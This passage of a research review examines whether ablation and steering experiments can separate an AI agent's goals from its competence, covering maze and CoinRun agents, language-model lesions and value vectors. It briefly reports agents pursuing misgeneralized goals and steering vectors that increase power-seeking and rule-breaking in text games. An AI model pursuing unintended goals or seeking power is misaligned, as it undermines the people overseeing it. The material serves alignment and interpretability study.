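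The softplus results show that the search is imperfect. A rotation is one kind of linear map, so the best linear subspaces can't be worse than the best rotated ones. Yet the index fell from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with general linear maps. A low index may therefore mean that the search failed to find subspaces that exist.

Saha and colleagues used ablation only on the recurrent networks. They also report that image-recognition models separate a picture's content from its style, and that language models separate grammar from meaning, but these results come from retrieval. For pictures, they found an image's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In one model, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely as those in the content subspace to share the image's style. Neighbours in the content subspace were about 5 times as likely as those in the style subspace to share its content.

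Retrieval shows where a model holds information, but the model may not use it. In their own motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues could predict the strength of the motion quite accurately from activity along one direction, and the strength of the colour from another, but removing either direction changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They acknowledge that a natural next step for the image models would be to remove the content subspace and test whether the model can still recognize textures but not objects.

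### Could the search create the separation?

Saha and colleagues search for subspaces by training Q to separate two tasks, and they keep whichever version from training scores best on a rough measure of that separation. The activity of 256 units can be divided in a vast number of ways, so a flexible enough search might find a convenient division in any network, much as Plunkett and Bandelow found double dissociations by making thousands of random lesions.

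To test this in the ten motion and colour networks, they compared each trained map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in different directions. They also trained maps after shuffling the correct answers, so that the answers no longer matched the activity.

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random directions | 0.0009 |
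| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

Neither control used the 11-task networks that produced the figures of 0.37 and 0.47. For those networks, the relevant evidence comes from pairs of tasks that should share mechanisms. In one such pair, the network compared two stimuli with or without a delay between them. In another, it compared stimuli with or without a distracting second set. The highest index for these pairs was 0.05, even after Saha and colleagues picked the most favourable settings for each.

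The image models gave similar results. The separation between content and style disappeared with shuffled labels. The search also failed to separate the content of a picture of a handwritten digit from the digit's category. This is the correct result, because the picture's exact content determines which digit it shows.

These controls make it unlikely that the search can create a spurious double dissociation, but they don't show what the subspaces do. The 11-task networks receive a signal that specifies which task to perform, and an ablation that blocked the effect of this signal for one task would impair only that task, even if the network used the same mechanism to carry out both. The tasks also aren't completely separate, since ablating the leftover block, z_rest, in the motion and colour networks reduced accuracy to about 72% on both judgments.

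### Abilities that fail together

Some related abilities seem to share mechanisms. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Language models that did better at one tended to do better at the other, with a correlation of 0.68 across 48 models.

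For the ablations, Tsvilodub and colleagues looked in 20 models for units that responded differently to two kinds of story. In one kind, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to predict where Tom will look. In the other, a bus now leaves an hour later, and the model has to give the time on the old printed schedule. Both involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about somebody's mind. The researchers zeroed up to 1% of the units, choosing those whose responses differed most between the two kinds of story. As a control, they ablated the same number of units whose responses differed least.

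Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control ablation did. Scores on two general language tests did not clearly fall. But the researchers could not confirm in a direct comparison that the ablation harmed pragmatics more than general language. They describe their evidence for shared machinery as "suggestive".

Even that may overstate the result, because the ablations harmed entity tracking about as much. Entity tracking is the ability to follow things and their states through a text, such as Tom's keys moving from the bowl to the drawer. The shared units might therefore track objects and have no specific role in reasoning about minds. The effect also came mainly from two of the four sets of stories. The set about what speakers intend to communicate, which is closest to pragmatics, did not produce it.

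This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues. Pragmatics would probably count as social reasoning in their scheme, so they would expect it to share neurons with theory of mind. Joint failure is also weaker evidence than a double dissociation, because it could equally come from damage to a shared component or from a lesion that hits two separate ones.

### Do damaged language models resemble patients?

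Closer comparison with patients only partly supports Han and colleagues' claim that the organization of their models mirrors that of the human brain. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion parameters each and looked for symptoms of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Chengcheng Wang and colleagues (2025) and Yifan Wang and colleagues (2026) had earlier claimed that lesioned language models reproduce recognized types of aphasia.

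For each lesion, Roll and colleagues set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one part of one layer to zero. That part was either attention, which brings in information from earlier words, or the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and contains the neurons that Han and colleagues studied. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the damaged models' answers for symptoms, along with 6,000 human texts, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from healthy people.

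All the symptoms appeared in the models, but in very different proportions:

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. In a smaller sample that speech-language pathologists had checked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts and three in the model texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

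Some of this contrast may come from the method. The models always chose the most probable next word, which encourages repetition. Rare symptoms also have little chance to occur together. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but they conclude that the differences far outweigh the similarities, and that the pattern of human symptoms depends on how the human brain happens to be organized.

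Damage to the models' early layers mostly caused problems with grammar and meaning, while damage somewhat past the middle caused more false starts and errors resembling mispronunciations. Attention lesions and feed-forward lesions produced slightly different mixtures of symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention lesions and in 59.4% after feed-forward lesions, so neither kind of damage came close to leaving language intact.

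Roll and colleagues chose their lesions by the model's architecture, whereas Han and colleagues chose neurons by their contribution to a task. The second approach produced much cleaner dissociations, as one would expect from Bullinaria and Chater's argument about random lesions in large networks. The aphasia results mainly call for caution in interpreting ablations, because a network may have a separate component for an ability without failing as a patient would when that component is damaged. Likewise, an agent that had lost a goal component might not behave like a person with apathy.

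None of the functions in these experiments is a motivation. In "Desires", one of Han and colleagues' social tasks, the model has to infer what Ali wants if he goes to the gym every day. A model that failed this task would be worse at working out other people's goals, but its own behaviour might still be directed at the same outcomes as before. The signal in the motion and colour networks is a little closer to a goal, because it determines which question the network answers, but the experimenters supply it on every trial.

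## Has a goal been separated from competence in a trained network?

Researchers have changed where a trained agent goes, apparently without harming its ability to get there. In another agent, they have removed part of the skill, apparently without affecting the rest of its behaviour. But no published experiment is known to have made both changes in one network and measured, after each, the agent's choice of goal and its success in reaching it.

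The most direct attempt to separate a goal from competence is an early one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes.

### A maze network with two destinations

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. It receives a picture of the maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions, which are moving in each of the four directions and standing still. The agent always starts at the bottom left. In training, it received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

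In training, the cheese had been at or near the top-right corner of the maze, much as the coin in CoinRun had been at or near the end of the level. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner in others.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner often run together until they split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. The agent's move there shows which destination it is heading for. This is a good measure of choice because neither move takes more skill than the other.

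The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square. The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances. It was more likely to do so if the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line.

Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that plans its route efficiently, because the agent has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The evidence is thin, since leaving out straight-line distance lowered prediction accuracy only to 81.7%. But the agent clearly has no fixed preference for the cheese or the corner.

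### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each grid corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations wherever the cheese was.

To check whether the network used this information, they ran it on one maze and replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a second maze. If the channels tell the rest of the network where the cheese is, the replacement should affect the network's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze.

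The researchers tried this in 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The first figure would not be 100% even if these channels carried all the network's information about the cheese, because the new position might lie in the same direction as the old one and the agent sometimes ignores cheese. The 11% is more of a problem, because it means the channels also affect behaviour in a way that doesn't depend on where the cheese is.

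A second test compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random. This time the researchers measured the average change in the probabilities of all actions, at every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, moving the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing those channels had more than two-thirds of its full effect even when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that moving the cheese should have made a bigger difference if the channels carried only its position. They may have selected channels that have a large influence in general. The averages also don't show where the changes occurred, and a large change at one decision square can matter more than small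 changes everywhere else.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to 5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The method did not work for every location. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target, and the agent sometimes did not respond to the edit, just as it sometimes did not respond to cheese.

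To measure how well the edit worked, the researchers used the probabilities of the actions along the direct route to the target:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the agent makes the right first and second moves, and n is the number of moves. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

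These values are lower than they may look. If P is 0.65 on a ten-move route, the agent will complete the route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it may still get there with detours.

P also can't separate goals from competence, because it falls both when the agent heads for another destination and when it heads for the target but takes wrong turns. The move at the decision square is a purer measure of choice, but the experiment had no equally pure measure of skill, such as how often the agent reaches the destination it has chosen.

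### Vectors that work in only one direction

Another method changed the whole layer at once. Mini and colleagues recorded its activations with the agent at the start of a maze, once with the cheese present and once without it. They call the difference the cheese vector:

cheese vector = A(cheese) − A(no cheese)

They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step while the agent moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector instead had no effect on its choices.

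The researchers made a second vector, for the top-right corner, by altering a maze so that a path led to the extreme top right and subtracting the original maze's activations from those for the altered maze. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, which surprised the researchers, who had thought that the two changes might interfere with each other.

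A vector that measured how strongly the agent was drawn to the cheese should work in both directions. Some arithmetic suggests why this one might not. At the start of the maze, subtracting it gives:

A(cheese) − [A(cheese) − A(no cheese)] = A(no cheese)

The result is exactly the activity that the layer would have if there were no cheese. Everything later in the network depends on this layer, so at the starting square the agent must behave as if the maze were empty. Adding the vector gives 2A(cheese) − A(no cheese), which generally doesn't match any maze that the network could encounter. The same reasoning applies roughly to the top-right vector:

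| Change | Activity at the starting square | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract cheese vector | Same as without cheese | Agent pursues cheese much less |
| Add cheese vector | Matches no ordinary maze | None |
| Add top-right vector | Similar to a maze with a path to the extreme top right | Agent heads for the corner more |
| Subtract top-right vector | Matches no ordinary maze | No reduction in heading for the corner |

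Both vectors worked in the direction that imitates a real maze and failed in the other direction. The explanation that they work by imitating a real maze is exact only when the agent is at the starting square, and the researchers measured its choices at the decision square. This explanation still fits the results better than the idea that each vector controls the strength of one of the agent's motives.

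### Is the agent indifferent to the cheese or blind to it?

In the table of two lesions and two measures, subtracting the cheese vector belongs in the first row, as a lesion to the supposed goal component. The evidence for that row is partial:

| | Which outcome the agent makes for | How well it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the cheese vector | Changed from cheese to corner in many mazes | Apparently spared in the published examples |
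| Lesion to navigation | No such lesion | No such lesion |

In the published examples, after the researchers subtract the vector, the agent still follows corridors towards the top right. But their measurements across 100 mazes cover only the first move towards each destination, so they don't show whether the agent reached the corner as reliably as before.

The second row is empty because Mini and colleagues were looking for goals and did not try to damage the agent's ability to navigate. Filling it would require a lesion that makes the agent run into walls or dead ends on the way, but still turn towards the same destination at the decision square. Without that result, we can't tell whether the network has a separate component for navigation.

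The first row also has a deeper problem, which is that an agent might stop pursuing cheese either because it is no longer drawn to it or because it can no longer detect it. Mini and colleagues compared subtracting the cheese vector with removing the cheese from the picture. The agent behaved the same way in both cases in two of their example mazes, but not in a third. They conclude that subtracting the vector works mostly, but not entirely, by hiding the cheese from the agent.

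Their transfer experiment supports the same conclusion. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another maze with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This is what we would expect if the lesion hides one patch of the maze. If it removed the agent's interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is.

The lesion may therefore have impaired the agent's perception, like the visual part of face blindness, rather than its desire. An agent that walks past cheese it can't detect may be as strongly disposed as ever to pursue cheese it can detect, just as the teacher with Capgras delusion may still have cared about his wife.

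The experiments with the 11 channels have the same ambiguity. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere, the agent acted as if the cheese were there, going to that location if it was near the corner and ignoring it if it was far away. The channels seem to contain the position of the cheese, while something else in the network determines whether the agent goes there.

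The agent often does not move towards the cheese, and it can respond differently to cheese that the channels represent equally clearly. Detecting cheese and pursuing it therefore can't be the same thing, even in a simple network that uses the position of the cheese only to move towards it. The part of the network that causes this difference in response would be a better candidate for a goal component than the channels, but Mini and colleagues did not isolate it. To show that a lesion affected desire alone, researchers would need a task in which the agent has to use the position of the cheese for something other than moving towards it.

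Later work has extended the approach to other games. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, that plays the game Heist. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the doors between it and a gem. Heist has more possible targets than the maze, and the fixed order determines which one a competent agent should pursue next. The researchers call replication in other environments and architectures the most critical task for future work. The maze results also need replication, because the lesions come from a single network.

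### Blinding an agent to one hazard

A CoinRun experiment comes closer to filling the missing second row. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identified which on-screen features an agent responded to, including hazards such as buzzsaws. They then edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to certain hazards, while trying to leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. They checked each edit by looking at which hazards made the edited agent fail.

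This resembles the predicted result of a competence lesion, in which the CoinRun agent keeps going in the same direction but runs into an enemy. The damage is also selective, because the edits targeted particular hazards.

This result does not fully establish the second half of a double dissociation, in which competence is impaired but the goal is spared. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is at the end, so an agent that keeps moving right might be pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. To show that the edit had spared the goal, the researchers would have needed levels with the coin somewhere else. The edit also removed only the agent's ability to detect a particular hazard. An agent that can't detect buzzsaws may still have the skill to jump over them if it could.

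Perception is therefore a confound in both experiments. Hiding the cheese from the network looks like a change of goal, and hiding a buzzsaw looks like a loss of skill, but both lesions may simply impair detection of different objects. If so, combining the results would show a double dissociation between detecting targets and detecting hazards. This would provide little evidence about whether a network's goals are separate from its competence.

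The two lesions were also in different networks that played different games. Comparing them has the same weakness as comparing two patients, and the difference in games weakens the comparison further.

### When the critic and the actor disagree

An obvious place to look for a goal is the part of an agent that estimates how good each situation is. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with a method that uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. During training, the critic's predictions help determine which of the actor's moves become more likely.

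The researchers measured the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level, even though only the coin had ever produced reward.

The actor and the critic had learned different things. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent reached the wall and fell after the agent ran through it. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall or turned back.

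The critic's estimates therefore did not match the agent's behaviour, even without a lesion. Hilton and colleagues found a milder example in their CoinRun agent. The network sometimes responded to a feature that was not on the screen. This response made its reward prediction inaccurate but was too brief to affect the agent's actions.

A part of a network that represents value may not be the agent's goal. Once an actor-critic agent is trained, the actor selects moves without using the critic's value predictions. Deleting the critic's output would change neither where the agent went nor how well it got there. A researcher running an ablation study could correctly find that this output represents value and still be wrong to conclude that it reveals what the agent pursues.

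The mismatch also resembles the difference between liking and wanting, since the critic assigns the highest value to the wall while the agent runs past it. The comparison is loose because the critic predicts future reward, whereas liking in Berridge's experiments was a reaction to a taste already in the animal's mouth.

### Moving the goal inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grids with walls. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It chose an optimal step 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids.

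The mistakes could mean that the model was not pursuing the goal square, or that its representation of the layout was wrong. To distinguish between these, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that try to read information from a larger network's activations, and used them to reconstruct the map that the model appeared to be using. The map showed the rough positions of the agent and the goal well but the positions of walls poorly.

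On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The same distinction makes the cheese vector hard to interpret, but here the researchers try to draw it by measuring what the model represents.

A wrong step could match an inaccurate map by chance, so the figure should be compared with the rate expected by chance. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four possible steps are optimal, so a random step would be right half the time. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's choices slightly less well than the real grid did. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal on the reconstructed map and 86.9% on the real grid.

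Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using a single best guess for each position when the model's representation is blurred. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more steps than the real grid did. But more candidates also give any step more chances to count as optimal.

Reading a location from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers therefore tried patching in activations from grids where either the agent or the goal was in a different place. In these preliminary experiments, patching changed the model's choices only when it was done in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or at the position just before the model's answer. Patching one layer at a time at the positions where the probes worked had no effect.

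This is much less specific than setting one activation in the maze network. Replacing every layer's activity at the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. Replacing it just before the answer may only copy an answer the model has already computed. Neither result identifies a component that sets the goal and could be damaged while leaving navigation intact.

The model's behaviour is better evidence that its choices can change while its skill remains. In grids with a key and a locked door on the way to the goal, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Its wrong steps were towards the key 75% of the time.

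In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of attempts. Compared with the same grid without a key, the share of its steps that were optimal rose from 74.3% to 76.0%, but the share of attempts that reached the goal fell from 75.5% to 71.4%.

Langosco and colleagues had earlier found a stronger attraction to keys in a game-playing agent. They rewarded it for opening chests and trained it in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When they put it in levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, though half of the keys were useless.

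That agent's interest in keys could have come from the reward. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the language model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. In both cases, a key changed where a competent agent went. But adding a key to the map changes only the setting, so it can't show which parts of the network are responsible.

### Damaging neurons that predict success

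The most dramatic lesion in a language model affected competence, although the researchers were targeting value. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They used the probe to find the neurons with the most information about this, which they called value neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the running record that passes from layer to layer.

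The researchers then set the top 1% of these neurons to zero in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without this change, the model solved 75.2% of them. For comparison, they also zeroed random neurons and neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding the most important parts of a network.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Wanda neurons zeroed |
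|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The damage was partly selective. After the lesion in layer 2, the model's accuracy also fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Factual recall changed less, going from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. But of the four lesions, the one in layer 2 harmed mathematics the least. The lesion in layer 5 left the model able to solve almost nothing, and it might have destroyed factual recall too.

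In the term "value neurons", "value" means the probability that the model will get the answer right, which is closer to confidence than to wanting something. A person can be sure of failing at a task and still want to succeed. This is one reason the term doesn't justify concluding that a lesion to the model's motivation destroyed its competence.

The neurons' predictions were also only modestly accurate. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the value neurons gave the first a higher score 67% of the time across four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50%, and question length alone gave 62%. So the neurons may partly represent how difficult the question looks.

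Xu and colleagues describe their lesions as preliminary evidence and mention two possible confounds. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and zeroing a few very active neurons could disrupt a model regardless of what they represent. Either confound would weaken the evidence linking the loss of accuracy to value.

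Even if the neurons represent value, a lower score doesn't show what kind of failure the lesion caused. The model might have kept trying to solve the problems but made mistakes, like a patient with apraxia, or it might have made less effort, like a patient with apathy. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to measure what the damaged model was attempting, or let it choose between problems, as well as count its correct answers.

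Effort and ability are hard to separate in language models even without lesions. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks. They also asked for five separate ratings, which a statistical analysis grouped into a "want" factor (interest, challenge and value) and an "able" factor (mastery and fear).

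This looks like the division between goals and competence, but the two factors had a correlation of 0.66, so each accounted for about 44% of the variation in the other. The ratings were somewhat connected to behaviour, since a model that had to choose one of two tasks and do it tended to choose the one it had rated more highly in a separate conversation.

Nahum and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt saying that a task was probably too difficult and that effort would make no real difference. The models then avoided the task when they had an alternative, and did it worse when they had to do it. The researchers did not damage the models, so these results can't show whether a lesion could affect choice without affecting success, or the reverse.

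### Changing the values a model expresses

Values in the everyday sense are somewhat closer to goals. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of language models that make them express values such as benevolence, achievement and power. They asked whether a model uses the same mechanism to express a value unprompted, which they call intrinsic expression, as it does when a prompt tells it to prioritize that value. (This is a different group from the Han and colleagues who separated language from reasoning.)

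They collected answers that expressed a value and answers that did not, and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. This gave one vector for intrinsic expression and another for prompted expression. They then sorted the neurons that contribute to these vectors into three groups: those that push activity in a direction common to both, those specific to intrinsic expression, and those specific to prompted expression.

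Han, Lim and colleagues tested the neurons by making them more active than usual. All three groups could make a model express the value more strongly, and the shared neurons often had the largest effect. Extra activity in these neurons is therefore enough to increase the expression of a value. But this test did not lesion the neurons, so the model might express the value just as much without them.

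Adding the vectors themselves gave a similar result. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the intrinsic vector raised scores by an average of 1.74 points and the prompted vector by 2.21. After the researchers removed from each vector what it shared with the other, the intrinsic vector raised scores by 0.47 points, while the prompted vector still raised them by 1.62. The two mechanisms therefore overlap, but prompting also has an effect of its own.

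Part of this addition seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values studied. When the researchers added the average difference to a model's activity, the model got better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations. It hardly improved at producing strictly formatted data, which already seemed beyond its abilities. Han, Lim and colleagues conclude that this part of the mechanism changes how a model uses its existing skills and doesn't create new ones.

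That is some evidence that what a model is disposed to do and what it can do are separate. But expressing a value in a questionnaire is not the same as pursuing an outcome. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests how models behave in text-based games, comes closer to testing the latter. Adding the power vector increased power-seeking and rule-breaking in these games, and adding the benevolence vector reduced both.

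The experiments provide less evidence about whether competence survives. As the researchers made the vectors stronger, questionnaire scores rose but performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, got worse. They therefore chose the greatest strength that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points. The loss of competence in their main results is small partly because they made this choice, and stronger versions of the same change would have changed both measures at once. They also did not look for the reverse, a change that lowers the MMLU score but leaves the model's values intact.

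## How can ablation mislead?

Some faults in ablation experiments can make a network look as if it has separate parts for two functions when it doesn't, and others can hide a separation that exists.

### What to put in place of a unit's activation

An ablated unit still passes a number to the next layer, so the experimenter has to choose that number. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes the information the unit carried about the current input, and only this harm shows what the unit contributed. Spoofing adds false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

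Zeroing a unit causes spoofing when the unit's value is not normally zero. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every component reads from and adds to a shared record. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore disturb later components that matter. Replacing the component's output with its average value is less likely to do this.

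Li and Janson propose replacing the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures how much the two differ, and E is the average over inputs. The constant a* is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the current one. Neither do zero, the average or a value from a random input. If one of these does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

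They tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences about two people, in which the model has to name the one who receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did the following share of the damage that other methods did:

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Average | 33.0% |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% |

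So at least 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. A study that compared two zeroing lesions might mainly measure how much each one disrupted later layers through spoofing, which could produce a false double dissociation.

Optimal ablation requires researchers to search for the constant, and the search may miss the best value. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes starting from the average and adjusting it for up to 1,000 steps. Li and Janson also acknowledge that a component may have no neutral value.

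Some ablation methods can also miss a goal, because they remove only information about the input, and a fixed goal may be the same for every input. Suppose that one unit in the CoinRun agent always has an activation of 5, and this makes the agent go right. The unit's average, its value on any other input and the least harmful constant are all 5, so replacing its activation with any of them would change nothing, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the unit was irrelevant. Zeroing would remove the signal, but it might also make the agent run left, as in the earlier example with g − 2.

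### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that the usual replacements often don't remove a signal so much as change its strength. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If an experimenter sets such a neuron to the value v, the dose is:

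λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4. On the true statement, Δ is −4 and zeroing gives a dose of −2, which reverses and doubles the signal. On the false statement, Δ is 4 and the dose is 2, which only doubles it. In both cases, zeroing makes the neuron signal "false" twice as strongly as it normally does for the false statement.

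Replacing the neuron's activation with its average gives a dose near zero for many pairs of inputs. But when the neuron's activations on the two inputs are almost equal, their difference Δ is tiny, so even a small distance between the average and the midpoint becomes a large dose. Choosing the dose deliberately and testing several values addresses this problem. This requires matched pairs of inputs, which are easy to write for true and false statements but harder to define for an agent's goal.

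### Backups and counterweights

Other parts of a network may compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues noticed this in 2022 while studying how GPT-2-small chooses the right name in sentences like those above. When they ablated the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that contributed most to this choice, "backup" heads took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between the layers of a larger model and called it the Hydra effect.

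*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the first example. GPT-2-small normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating the three main heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Someone who ablated only the main heads would greatly underestimate their importance.

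Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the main heads working and once with them removed, and finding heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the main heads are gone. Their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar overall damage. Removing these sets exposed the backups no better than chance, so general damage to the network does not explain the method's success.

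The method works only if the experimenter already knows the main components, and few circuits have documented backups to check it against. Self-repair can also change as a network learns, so an ablation result from one stage of training may not apply to another. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of one attention head increased steadily during further training and then shifted abruptly.

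Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on in response to damage. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict changed roughly in a straight line with the dose:

contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the component's contribution when the earlier signal is absent, and γ is how that contribution changes as the signal gets stronger. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight that always partly opposes the earlier signal. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair.

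With invented values of own = 2 and γ = −2, the component contributes 0 in the intact network, where λ is 1, and 2 after an ablation sets λ to 0. It would look like a dormant backup that had switched on, even though it followed the same rule in both cases.

Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The proportion of counterweights may be lower elsewhere, because the researchers chose components linked to words for truth and falsity. They also studied only one task, with one-word answers. Under either explanation, ablating a goal component might barely change the agent's choices, which would hide a real double dissociation. If other components can compensate for only one of two functions, ablation may instead produce a false double dissociation, as in Chater's example of the right-handed woman.

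### When the whole network gets worse

A lesion that damages everything can look specific if the experimenter measures only one thing. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) lesioned six language models to find out which of their weights make their internal activity resemble brain activity. (This is a different group from the Cui and colleagues who tested lesion network mapping.)

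They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing the top 1% of the weights that mattered for all three languages reduced the models' ability to predict the brain activity by 60%.

But the lesion also severely damaged the models' language ability. One model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between when it predicts the next word, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Its vocabulary has only about 150,000 words and word fragments, so it was predicting much worse than random guessing would. That damage could by itself explain why the model's activity no longer resembled that of a person following a story.

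Cui and colleagues acknowledge this confound. They had compared the lesion with the removal of random weights, but this controls for how many weights are missing, not for how much ability is lost. They propose two better controls:
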